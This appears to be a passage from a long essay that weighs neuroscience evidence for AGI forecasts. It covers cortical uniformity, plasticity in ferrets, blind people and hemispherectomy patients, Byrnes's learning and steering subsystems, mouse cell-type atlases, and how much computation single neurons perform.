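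Similar tissue does not imply a common learning rule. Two regions with the same layers could strengthen their synapses under different conditions, and the difference would not be visible on an ordinary microscope slide. Nor does a common rule require similar structure, since engineers apply backpropagation to networks with very different layouts. Uniform tissue also does not guarantee general ability. The cerebellum is more regular than the cortex and has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet some of the few people born without one have grown up able to hold a conversation and live fairly ordinary lives, though they move clumsily and slur their speech.

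Of the three versions of uniformity that Marblestone described to Karnofsky, Mountcastle's is the strongest, a common computation. A popular candidate for the next strongest, a common learning rule, is predictive coding. Let x be the signals arriving at a region, r the region's own activity, and W the weights that turn this activity into a prediction of x. The prediction error is

e = x − Wr

and two adjustments make it smaller:

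Δr ∝ Wᵀe  and  ΔW ∝ e rᵀ

In predictive coding, a region of cortex revises its interpretation of what is out there within a fraction of a second. It learns more slowly, by changing the weights of its connections. Each weight changes according to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other, both of which could plausibly be available to the synapse. The equations don't refer to light or sound, so the same rule would work for either, or for signals from another part of the cortex. Neuroscientists have some physiological evidence of predictive coding in visual and auditory cortex. They have mostly theory for the prefrontal cortex, where evidence would be most useful to forecasters because that region does much of the planning.

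### Universal learner or evolved modules

Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience, extended the idea from the cortex to the whole mind in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). A universal learning machine, as Cannell defines it, starts with a rough expectation about which models of the world are likely, an initial measure of what is good or bad for it, and a general learning algorithm. It learns everything else. On this view, the brain's only innate parts are the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture, and a small library of simple circuits that Cannell compares to a computer's operating system.

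Cannell contrasts this with "evolved modularity", the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate ones for tasks such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. Cannell points out that the two sides differ mainly over how much of the method for each task is in the genome and how much a person learns. For this reason, some AGI forecasters have made the uniformity of the cortex an explicit variable in their forecasts.

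Brain regions sit in the same places and do the same jobs from person to person, with very small differences. This is awkward for the idea of a universal learner, as Cannell concedes. But a region can have a fixed location without having an innate algorithm. In readers, the visual word form area, a patch of cortex that responds to written words, sits in roughly the same place in the left hemisphere. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so evolution can't have built a reading module. The area most likely takes on reading because it receives detailed visual input and is well connected to language areas. The consistent layout of brain regions is therefore strong evidence that the wiring plan is innate, but rather weak evidence that the algorithms are.

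Cannell also relies on the fact that many kinds of learning algorithm, given natural images or sounds, develop units that resemble real cortical cells, and calls this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis". It doesn't prove the hypothesis, because if many different algorithms arrive at the same features, two regions with similar features could still use different algorithms. It does show that the data can do much to determine which features develop.

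*The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) argues against uniformity. Decades of searching had not produced agreement on what the supposed standard circuit computes, and the paper suggested that the cortex instead uses a range of elementary operations, much as a microprocessor has a set of basic instructions. Candidates include holding an item in working memory, routing information, putting actions in order, and binding a value to a variable, as a listener must do to keep track of who bit whom. The paper compared the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of identical blocks that a user can configure into different circuits. Cannell, who argues for a general-purpose cortex, makes the same comparison. Both sides can therefore accept that the tissue looks the same everywhere, but they disagree about whether genes or experience do most of the configuring.

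Looking for things people can't learn is unlikely to settle the question, because a general learner may be too slow to learn some things in a lifetime. Cannell observes that an old Intel 486 processor is still a general computer even if some calculations would take it longer than that. Since the hypothesis can survive any failure to learn, it needs a different test, and the best one available is to change the input to a region of cortex and see what happens.

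### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets. In newborn animals, the researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and fibres from the retina grew into it instead. Visual signals then travelled from the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex by the usual route. The researchers did not operate on the cortex.

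Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the rewired auditory cortex of four such animals. In normal visual cortex, neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same angle. The map of these preferences has "pinwheels", points around which all the angles are arranged. Neurons in the rewired cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but their map was much less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The new input had also changed the sideways connections. A dye injected at one spot marked about 12 separate patches of connected cells, as in visual cortex, compared with about 4 in normal auditory cortex. But the patches were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex.

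The ferrets could also perceive light with their auditory cortex, according to the Pallas lab's page on the behavioural experiment, which Sarah Pallas began as a member of Sur's laboratory. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights. The ferrets still treated lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual pathway on the rewired side, but not after they also destroyed the auditory cortex on that side. The animals could tell finer stripes from coarser ones through the rewired pathway, but with lower acuity than normal. Later work in Pallas's laboratory found that the rewired cortex also handled sound less well. However, *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* reports that hamsters with similar rewiring distinguished visual patterns as well as normal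 animals.

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual reading of these results. They set three conditions for calling a region reorganised: it must receive a new input, it must perform a computation it does not perform in an ordinary brain, and the animal's behaviour must depend on both. They accept that the ferrets had a new input and new responses. But the task they discuss required only detecting a light, which doesn't require a map of angles. The results with stripes are harder for them to dismiss, because telling fine stripes from coarse ones requires more than detecting a light, though it doesn't test angle either.

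Makin and Krakauer argue instead that the auditory and visual areas already have similar circuits, so a generic operation that normally works on sound also works on light. Sur's group had suggested nearly the same thing in its early reports. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the cortex reorganises, but it supports the claim that the cortex is uniform. A cortex that ran one algorithm everywhere would never need to acquire a new one, and Mountcastle did not claim that it would.

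They also question how far the result extends, which is more damaging for Mountcastle. They call it an open question whether the experiment would have worked if the visual fibres had reached the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the shared features of the primary sensory areas. The ferret experiment is good evidence that two sensory regions learn in similar ways, but not much evidence about planning.

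The cortex might instead have several inborn programs and switch on the visual one when visual signals arrive, much as a stem cell turns into one tissue or another depending on its surroundings. The ferret experiments don't exclude this. But a switch should produce something close to a normal visual cortex, and Sharma and colleagues found something between visual and auditory cortex. That looks more like a general learning algorithm working in tissue organised for hearing. Some of the order also came from the receiving tissue. Later work found that chemical markers in the auditory thalamus guide the arriving retinal fibres into an orderly arrangement.

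### Deaf cats and blind people

Studies of deaf animals show how the cortex can adapt without anyone rerouting fibres. Some white cats are born deaf, and they are better than hearing cats at detecting motion and at locating things at the edge of their view. In work that Makin and Krakauer review, researchers temporarily shut down patches of these cats' auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling a higher auditory area that normally locates sounds removed the advantage in locating things by sight, and cooling another higher area removed the advantage in detecting motion. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on vision. In a separate experiment, cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to turn towards a visual target. Each study used only a few animals, but the results suggest that an area can change the sense it serves while keeping its function, such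 as working out where something is.

Much of the human evidence comes from people who have been blind since birth or early childhood. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites brain scans showing that blind people's visual cortex was active when they read Braille and, in another study, when they located sounds. The article takes this as support for the idea that the cortex is a blank slate at birth. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Cannell cites a 2011 study in which they processed the echoes largely in visual cortex.

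Activity in a region doesn't prove that the region is doing anything useful, so researchers have tried disrupting it. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the mistakes blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious, because pulses there disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which ought to matter at least as much. Pulses over visual cortex also interfere with understanding words, so the mistakes in Braille may have had little to do with touch. Repeated pulses also affect tissue beyond the targeted spot.

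Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, describe evidence for two accounts of how the visual cortex changes in blind people. In the first, each region keeps its normal task but takes its input from another sense. An area that tracks visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and moving touches in blind people, and face-selective regions respond to faces explored by hand. In the second, a region of the developing cortex can take on almost any function, depending on the input it receives through its connections. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) supports this second account with findings that "visual" regions in blind people respond to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) also defend it in *Developing cortex is functionally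 pluripotent*.

Mountcastle's hypothesis fits the second account better. Parsing a sentence has very little in common with finding edges, so if tissue that normally finds edges can learn to parse sentences, its learning rule must be quite general. These findings are probably the best evidence for a uniform cortex, and also the most disputed. Makin and Krakauer think the experiments on language and mathematics leave too many alternative explanations open. They suspect blindness mostly amplifies weak signals that were already there. In sighted people, too, researchers can tell from activity in higher visual areas which category of sound a person is hearing.

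Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they don't think amplification alone explains the results. An amplified signal wouldn't obviously grow stronger as sentences became more grammatically complex, and in one study the people with more activity in these regions also did better on tests of syntax. This seems right, although the correlation doesn't show that the visual cortex is doing the parsing. It could be receiving the results of parsing done elsewhere.

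There is also good evidence that much of the original layout survives without sight. Xiao and colleagues describe how, even in people born without eyes, activity in the early visual areas is correlated in a pattern that follows the normal map of the visual field. People with achromatopsia have no working cone cells, so the very centre of the retina sends little or nothing to the brain. According to a reviewer's summary of *Hierarchical cortical plasticity in congenital sight impairment*, their early visual areas show no large-scale remapping to use the idle cortex. When surgeons removed dense cataracts that children as old as 12 had had from birth, the children could see something at once and even experienced some of the usual visual illusions. Their visual cortex was evidently still usable for vision, but a cataract lets some light through, so it may never have been wholly deprived of input.

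Tian's *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared brain activity at rest in 30 blind adults, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 sighted infants. The coupling between activity in the infants' secondary visual areas and the rest of the brain was more like that of blind adults than sighted adults. The sighted pattern may therefore develop through vision, rather than being present from birth and lost in blindness. But a reviewer noted that some connections were closer to those of sighted adults and others matched neither group of adults. This mixture is what one would expect if genes set up a rough pattern of connections and experience then strengthened some and weakened others.

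Timing also limits what the cortex can learn. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* states that large-scale change across the senses occurs only in people born without a sense. Xiao and colleagues describe some exceptions, such as a region that responds to voices in people who went blind later, but several effects are stronger with early blindness. If the cortex is a universal learner, it seems to lose much of that universality in childhood.

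### Missing hemispheres and early damage

One man had the whole left half of his brain removed at age five and later graduated from college, held a steady job and scored above average on intelligence tests. People who favour a uniform cortex often cite cases like this because most adults depend mainly on the left hemisphere for language.

Children who learn language after losing the left hemisphere are weaker evidence for a single cortical algorithm than they appear, because the right hemisphere has a near mirror image of every region in the left. In most people, the right hemisphere already takes some part in language. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe who processes language in the matching areas on the right, and these areas are also active in people with both lobes. Damage to either hemisphere around the time of birth can impair language. When a child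 loses the left hemisphere, a weaker copy of the language system therefore takes on a larger role, and visual or motor tissue does not have to learn grammar. These cases do suggest that half a cortex can be enough for ordinary intelligence, but that would lower a forecaster's estimate of the hardware needed by only a factor of two.

Other abilities usually don't come back. Doctors have recorded only a few spontaneous recoveries of the lost half of the visual field in people born with malformed visual areas, according to *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*. Strokes around birth usually leave lifelong problems with movement, thinking or behaviour, and Makin and Krakauer treat this as evidence against the idea that young cortex can take on any job.

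How strongly this counts against a common learning rule depends on why the recovery failed. Signals from each half of the visual field go to one side of the brain. If the tissue that normally receives them is destroyed, the other hemisphere may never get the data, and no learning rule can make up for that. Large strokes destroy the long fibres between regions as well as the regions themselves. Specific deficits in adults are even weaker evidence, because removing part of a trained artificial network would also cause a specific failure, even if every part had learned by backpropagation.

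A case that Martha Farah and colleagues reported in 2000 is harder to explain in this way. A boy known as Adam suffered brain damage from meningitis when he was a day old, before he could have learned much about faces. At 16 he still couldn't recognise them, though he was considerably better with objects. He had seen faces every day and had plenty of intact cortex. Either no other region had the connections needed to take over, or the lost tissue had something the rest lacked. One case isn't enough to tell which, but it does show that healthy cortex can't always do the work of a damaged region.

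### Cell types and wiring

When Marblestone complained in 2016 that nobody had detailed wiring maps comparing areas of the cortex, the evidence was mostly stained slices and indirect experiments like these. Researchers can now sort individual cells by which genes they have switched on. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted about 24,000 cells this way, taken from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, the primary visual area and a frontal area involved in planning movements. They found 133 cell types. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten their neighbours, occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron, which include the ones that send signals over long distances, occurred in only one.

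In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them, but in different proportions. The primary visual cortex differed most, having many more of the neurons that receive incoming signals and some specialised inhibitory neurons. Mountcastle's premise that the same cell types occur throughout the cortex therefore holds for broad classes but not for finer ones. The implications for learning are unclear, because neurons that send their output to different places could need to use different genes for that reason alone and still adjust their synapses in the same way.

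The MICrONS project, a large American collaboration, published the most detailed wiring map so far in April 2025. Its researchers recorded the responses of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse as it watched videos, then sliced a cubic millimetre of the same tissue and traced its connections, roughly 500 million synapses in all. The tissue included the primary visual area and parts of three higher ones. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, both within and between areas, so the researchers described this as a general wiring rule. Inhibitory neurons also connected selectively to certain cells, so the circuit is far from random.

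A common learning rule would be expected to produce a general wiring rule. But all four areas are visual, and they come from a single mouse. The comparison that matters most for AI, between a sensory area and one that plans or handles language, has not yet been made at this level of detail. A wiring map also shows only which connections exist at one point in time, not the procedure that produced them.

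The cortex may use more than one learning rule, even within a single neuron. William Wright and colleagues observed synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a task and reported in 2025 that the rule depended on the branch of the neuron. On some branches, a synapse grew stronger when its close neighbours were active at the same time, and on others when the whole neuron fired. Every region of the cortex could still use the same two rules, so the finding does not rule out a uniform algorithm, but that algorithm would need more than one equation.

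### What a common rule would save

On this evidence, the regions of the cortex probably don't all compute the same thing, though the sensory areas probably learn in broadly similar ways. It is plausible that the frontal areas do too, but this is largely untested. Genes also supply a wiring plan that experience can alter only within limits.

If the weaker claim holds for the whole cortex, researchers would not need a separate method for each area, and the wiring plan could be short. In 2016, Matthew Glasser and colleagues divided each human hemisphere's cortex into 180 areas. A table giving the strength of the connection from every area to every other, at one byte each, takes 180 × 180 = 32,400 bytes. Twenty adjustable settings for each area, such as how fast it learns and when it becomes less flexible, would add 3,600 bytes, for a total of 36 kilobytes, not much more than the code of nanoGPT.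 This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the learning rule and the detailed circuits within each area. But it shows how 180 regions with different jobs could come from a rather short design, so the number of specialised regions is a poor measure of how many discoveries AI still needs. Settings like these also don't have to be exactly right, since a slightly wrong connection strength usually makes the system only slightly worse.

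Uniformity helps less with finding the learning rule itself. If the cortex has only one rule, researchers still have to find it or a substitute, and its use in 180 cortical areas doesn't make it easier to find. AI researchers already have a general rule in backpropagation, and its success with images, speech and games is indirect evidence that one method can serve many purposes. Comparing cortical areas can't show whether backpropagation learns as well as the cortex does from a child's amount of experience. Uniformity also doesn't explain what goals the cortex's learning serves. Some of the signals that direct learning toward those goals come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and nobody has suggested that those regions are uniform.

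## Innate machinery outside the cortex, and whether AI needs it

The hypothalamus is an almond-sized group of cells at the base of the brain, and the brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. Together they control breathing, temperature, hunger, sleep and other things an animal can't safely learn by trial and error. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks they also supply the signals that train the rest of the brain. If he is right, the brain has a fairly simple part that learns and a complicated part that directs the learning, and forecasters need to know how much of the complicated part a machine would need.

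Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (relevant chapter last revised in January 2026) sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch". A region learns from scratch if its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience, like the output of an artificial network that starts with random weights. Byrnes puts more than 90 percent of the brain's volume in this group, which he calls the learning subsystem. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem, and says genes wire its circuits directly. The learning subsystem still has an inborn architecture and inborn learning rules, so Byrnes can accept that genes lay down the cortex's wiring plan while denying that the cortex starts with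 inborn knowledge.

On this theory, a squirrel's cortex and a person's run roughly similar algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards gaining status. Byrnes compares the steering subsystem's contents to what programmers call "business logic", the long lists of special rules in software such as tax programs. One rule in the steering subsystem might be that an underfed animal should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, grow more slowly and feel less pain.

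Byrnes also has an explanation for why mammals have two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. To a mouse, a dark shape growing larger overhead is probably a bird of prey, and mice are born with a circuit that makes them run from it. Genes can connect this circuit to a detector in the superior colliculus, because they also specify that detector, but they can't connect it to the visual cortex. The cortex learns its own patterns, so which of its neurons will represent birds can't be known in advance.

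### How an inborn circuit could respond to a joke

The same problem is much harder for human motives. People laugh at jokes and feel ashamed of professional mistakes, but the genes can't have specified which neurons would come to represent either. Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's solution in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. It relies on circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, which belong to the learning subsystem and learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For laughter, it would work like this:

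1. An inborn circuit in the hypothalamus sets off laughter when the senses pick up a mild sign of danger, such as tickling, and no sign of serious trouble. Many biologists think laughter evolved to signal that a fight is only play, and researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from a great many neurons in the cortex and tries to predict when the laughter circuit will fire.
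3. Inputs that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade.
4. The prediction goes back to the hypothalamus, which can use it to set off laughter or to adjust the reward it sends out.

The simplest version of this needs only two equations. Let cᵢ be the activity of cortical neuron i, and let s be 1 if the laughter circuit fires a moment later and 0 if it doesn't. The assessor's prediction p and the change in each weight are

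p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ  and  Δwᵢ ∝ (s − p)cᵢ

The equations don't refer to what any neuron represents. In a baby, the useful inputs may come from neurons that respond to an approaching hand. As the child's cortex learns more abstract patterns, neurons that represent teasing or a harmless social blunder can become useful too. The child then begins to laugh at things that don't involve touch.

But if the laughter circuit responded only to touch, every joke would be a false alarm, and the assessor would soon learn to stop responding to jokes. The scheme works only if the hypothalamus usually triggers laughter in response to the prediction, so that the laugh confirms it, and sensory input can still override the prediction when something is really wrong.

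Shame is a harder case. Marblestone's example is making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem has no representation of a scientist, but a Thought Assessor could learn the connection if some inborn cue had already triggered shame in childhood. For laughter that cue is tickling, but the cue for shame is not obvious. Marblestone suggested to Dwarkesh that the brain has rough inborn signs of status and friendliness, but he did not specify them. He also acknowledges in his essay that Byrnes's accounts of particular social instincts are not fully worked out. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, and much of the account therefore depends on cues that nobody has yet identified.

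### Cell types in the mouse brain

In December 2023, two groups extended the sorting of cells by gene activity from the cortex to the whole mouse brain. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 cell types, 97 percent of them neuronal. To compare regions, they counted how many types it took to account for 95 percent of the mapped cells in each small structure. The midbrain, the top of the brainstem, had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two lower parts of the brainstem.

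Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 types with different methods. Their main groups of neurons overlap, so the counts can't simply be added together:

| Group of neurons | Types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of those areas, the striatum and the pallidum | 1,051 |
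| Hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the habenula | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

Marblestone says that inborn circuits would need many cell types. For one particular neuron to connect to another without learning, the two have to recognise each other by the proteins they carry, and neurons with different proteins are different types. A learning network can start with a few types repeated many times.

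Two senior members of the first group have since adopted Byrnes's theory. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) propose that a region's number of cell types K scales with its number of neurons N roughly as K ∝ Nᵃ. In the learning regions, a is well below 1, so they grow mainly by adding neurons of the types they already have. In the steering regions, a is above 1, so doubling the neurons more than doubles the types. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, although the data came first.

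The atlases' counts are evidence against the version of the complex-machinery view that places most of the brain's evolved complexity in the cortex. Chen and Macosko recall that many researchers expected the cortex to be at least as varied as the retina, and that the neuroscientist Richard Masland estimated in 2004 that it might have as many as 1,000 cell types.

They are much weaker evidence that the variety exists to train the cortex. The brainstem also has to run the body. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order to keep food out of the airway. A region could need hundreds of cell types for jobs like that and send the cortex only a handful of training signals. Some of the variety may also reflect how an embryo builds a brain. *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* (2024) suggests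 that a good anatomical model could nearly account for so many types by their positions in the brain.

The numbers also depend on how different cells must be to count as separate types. Yao and colleagues found many closely related types in the lower part of the brain and fewer, more distinct types in the upper part. Even for dopamine neurons, one of the two atlases lists 13 types and the other more than 60.

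### Flies, songbirds and newborns

More direct evidence of specialised training signals comes from fruit flies, whose brain wiring researchers have mapped completely. Marblestone reports that flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. This would be surprising if brains learned from a single reward signal sent everywhere, so it is good support for the idea of many separate signals, though 20 is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that Byrnes expects in people.

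Songbirds provide evidence for another part of the theory, that learning can affect an animal's rewards. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Marblestone, dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the tutor's version or further from it, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. No gene could specify the tutor's song, so the reward must depend on a memory, which would be very hard to explain if rewards came only from fixed events such as eating. This shows that brains can base rewards on learned material, but not that they use Thought Assessors to do so, because comparing a sound with a memory is a different operation from predicting an inborn response.

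Mice flee from birds even if they have never encountered one. This fits the theory, but it also fits Zador's view that genes wire up ready-made skills, wherever in the brain those are. The same is true of two findings about human newborns. Within about an hour of birth, they turn further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a scrambled one, and newborns also attend especially to speech. It would help to know whether such behaviour survives without a cortex. Play largely does. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported in 1994 that rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth still play-fought as juveniles, which they shouldn't have done if the instinct to play were stored in the cortex.

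Chen and Macosko cite similar evidence for other drives. Stimulating particular groups of cells in these deep regions made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, and in some cases stimulating the hypothalamus or midbrain made people feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Circuits there can apparently set off shame, whatever normally triggers them. But nobody has traced a Thought Assessor from a learned concept to an inborn response in a mammal. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, point out that no scientist has a wiring diagram of a mammal's reward circuits, which a proper test would require.

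### Which drives a machine would need

Even if Byrnes is entirely right about the steering subsystem, AI researchers may be able to ignore most of it. He thinks general intelligence depends on only a few of its parts: probably curiosity, perhaps a tendency to attend to people and their language, and some signals that help set up the learning subsystem's architecture. Curiosity matters most at the start, before a system knows enough to seek out information for a purpose. It might not be enough on its own, because a curious machine could spend forever finding patterns in clouds. A drive to attend to speech would help, and the speech detector it requires is trivial to build with existing software.

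Byrnes thinks a machine could do without hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and all the social instincts. His main evidence is that some people with very unusual social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, can still do science and carry out elaborate plans. This shows that intelligence doesn't require the usual form of any one instinct, but not that a mind could develop without any of them, since these people have most of the ordinary human drives and grew up among others who taught them to speak. Byrnes also notes that the sociopaths he has known were more interested in manipulating people than manipulating toys.

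Language models are better evidence, because they learned language without faces, eye contact or a wish for approval, as Marblestone conceded to Dwarkesh. He also pointed out that checking a formal proof by computer gives a perfect training signal. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from this signal, solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The signal is very unlike a human drive, but most work has no such checker, and these systems had learned from human writing first.

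Human writing may be a substitute for the steering subsystem. People wrote about what their instincts made interesting to them, so a model that learns to imitate text starts with the results of human curiosity and social life. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), Byrnes argued that language models get their abilities mainly from imitation, while people get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning. He withdrew the word "plateau", which he had earlier used to describe the models' future, and said their abilities had somewhat surprised him. He still expects them to fall permanently short of people in some respects, especially on problems unlike anything in their training data.

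If the brain's complexity lies mostly in goals that a machine doesn't need, this favours earlier forecasts of human-level AI. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might need only a couple of tries to get a sufficient set of drives right, although he allows that it could be very hard. He gives a range of 5 to 25 years for superintelligent AI that works like a brain. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, also from early 2026, he leaves the date open and accepts that such a system could come out of research on language models. *Steering subsystems capabilities agency and alignment* goes further and argues that adding a steering subsystem to a language model could make it more capable very quickly.

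Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. According to figures Byrnes collected, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of the human brain, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's, 51 percent of a chicken's and 22 percent of a frog's. More flexible animals seem to have a larger share of learning tissue. But size may not be the whole explanation. Marblestone leans towards the view that the cortex already had the potential and that new social instincts made a larger cortex worth having.

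### Why evolved training signals could delay AI

Marblestone relies more than Byrnes does on training signals to explain how people learn so much from so little experience. He has proposed since 2016 that evolution built many cost functions. If so, different ones could operate at different stages of childhood, so that each lesson prepares a child for the next.

A computer model that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published in 2012, which Marblestone cites, shows how this could reduce the experience needed for learning. The model learned from ordinary video with no human labels, but it had one crude inborn rule, which was to notice when one thing makes another move. The thing that causes the movement is usually a hand, so the rule gave the model examples of hands to learn from, in place of a large number of labelled pictures. People usually look at what their hands are doing,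 so once the model could find hands and faces, it could learn to judge where someone was looking. An infant who can do that can attend to whatever a parent is attending to, which makes words much easier to learn.

If human learning depends on hundreds of rules like this one, AI that has to learn a new job from a few weeks of experience may need something equivalent, and researchers have hardly begun to look for it. The rules could be short. Dwarkesh suggested a reward function might take one line of code, so the brain might need only a thousand lines. At 50 bytes a line, that is 50 kilobytes, or one five-hundredth of Kurzweil's 25 megabytes, though the inborn senses those lines depend on would take much more.

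Even short rules can take a long time to find, but researchers can try a new training signal in days, and they don't need the signals behind behaviors such as burying nuts in squirrels. Where enough data exists, they can also use more of it to make up for a missing signal, as they have done with language. The delay is therefore likely to be longest for work that leaves few records and whose quality can't be checked automatically.

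Marblestone doesn't claim that the delay is long. He told Dwarkesh at the end of 2025 that his own expectation was "10-year-ish", and that he wasn't strongly claiming that language models couldn't reach human ability. He also called the set of drives needed for ability alone "pretty minimal", which is close to Byrnes's position. Both men think the main value of studying the steering subsystem for AI is learning how to give machines motives that people can live with. A machine could reach human ability long before anyone knew how to give it such motives.

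## How much computation one neuron performs

Even if the brain's design can be described briefly, matching its performance could take an enormous computer. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons does a million times as much computation as a unit in an artificial neural network, human-level AI may not arrive until hardware is far more powerful, even if researchers already have every idea they need.

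### Dendrites, synapses and molecules

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. A large neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses on its dendrites. Signals from distant branches reach the cell body later and weaker than signals from near ones, so a signal's effect depends on where it arrives. A branch can also fire a small spike of its own when several neighbouring synapses are active at almost the same time.

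Many of these local spikes depend on NMDA receptors, which let much current into the cell only when a signal has arrived at the synapse and the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. In the simulations in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, two signals in quick succession produced a much larger response when the synapses had NMDA receptors.

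Some dendrites can compute "one or the other, but not both", a function that no single artificial unit of the standard kind can compute. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a dendrite of a human cortical neuron that fires a calcium spike in response to either of two inputs, but not when both arrive together. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, this can happen because the spikes are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrink as the input gets stronger.

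Synapses change too. A synapse that has just passed on several signals may respond more weakly or more strongly for the next second or so, and longer-lasting changes store what the brain learns. Signals arriving at a neuron can also set off chains of reactions among its proteins. Some of these reactions switch genes on or off, changing what the cell makes over the following minutes and hours.

### Networks trained to imitate one neuron

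Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure this complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron. They took an existing computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, which included its branching shape and twelve kinds of electrical channel. They fed random patterns of signals to its synapses and recorded its output every millisecond. Then they used backpropagation to train networks to predict the cell's voltage and firing from the same signals. They did the same for some simpler cases.

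| What the network had to imitate | Network that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A textbook "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | One hidden unit |
| A single dendritic branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 4 units |
| The full rat neuron without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units |
| The full rat neuron | Seven hidden layers of 128 units |

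Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the seven-layer network assigned the higher probability of firing to the right one 99 percent of the time. The final version of the paper, published in 2021, gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, puts the size at 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

NMDA receptors account for most of the depth. They make each synapse respond to the voltage its neighbours have produced over the last few tens of milliseconds, and the results interact again on their way to the cell body. Without these receptors, inputs mostly add up, which one layer can handle.

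The size of the network is only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, because a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. Their simplest case shows how far off such a limit can be. The voltage V of their integrate-and-fire neuron fades by about 5 percent every millisecond, so a program can update it with

V(t) = 0.95 × V(t − 1) + the weights of any synapses that have just received a signal

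Simulating this neuron directly takes two or three operations per millisecond at the study's input rates, including the check against the threshold. The network that imitated it had 8,000 weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of the last 80 milliseconds. Each prediction takes 16,000 operations if the program evaluates all of them. Estimating the neuron's computation from the network's would therefore give a figure several thousand times too high.

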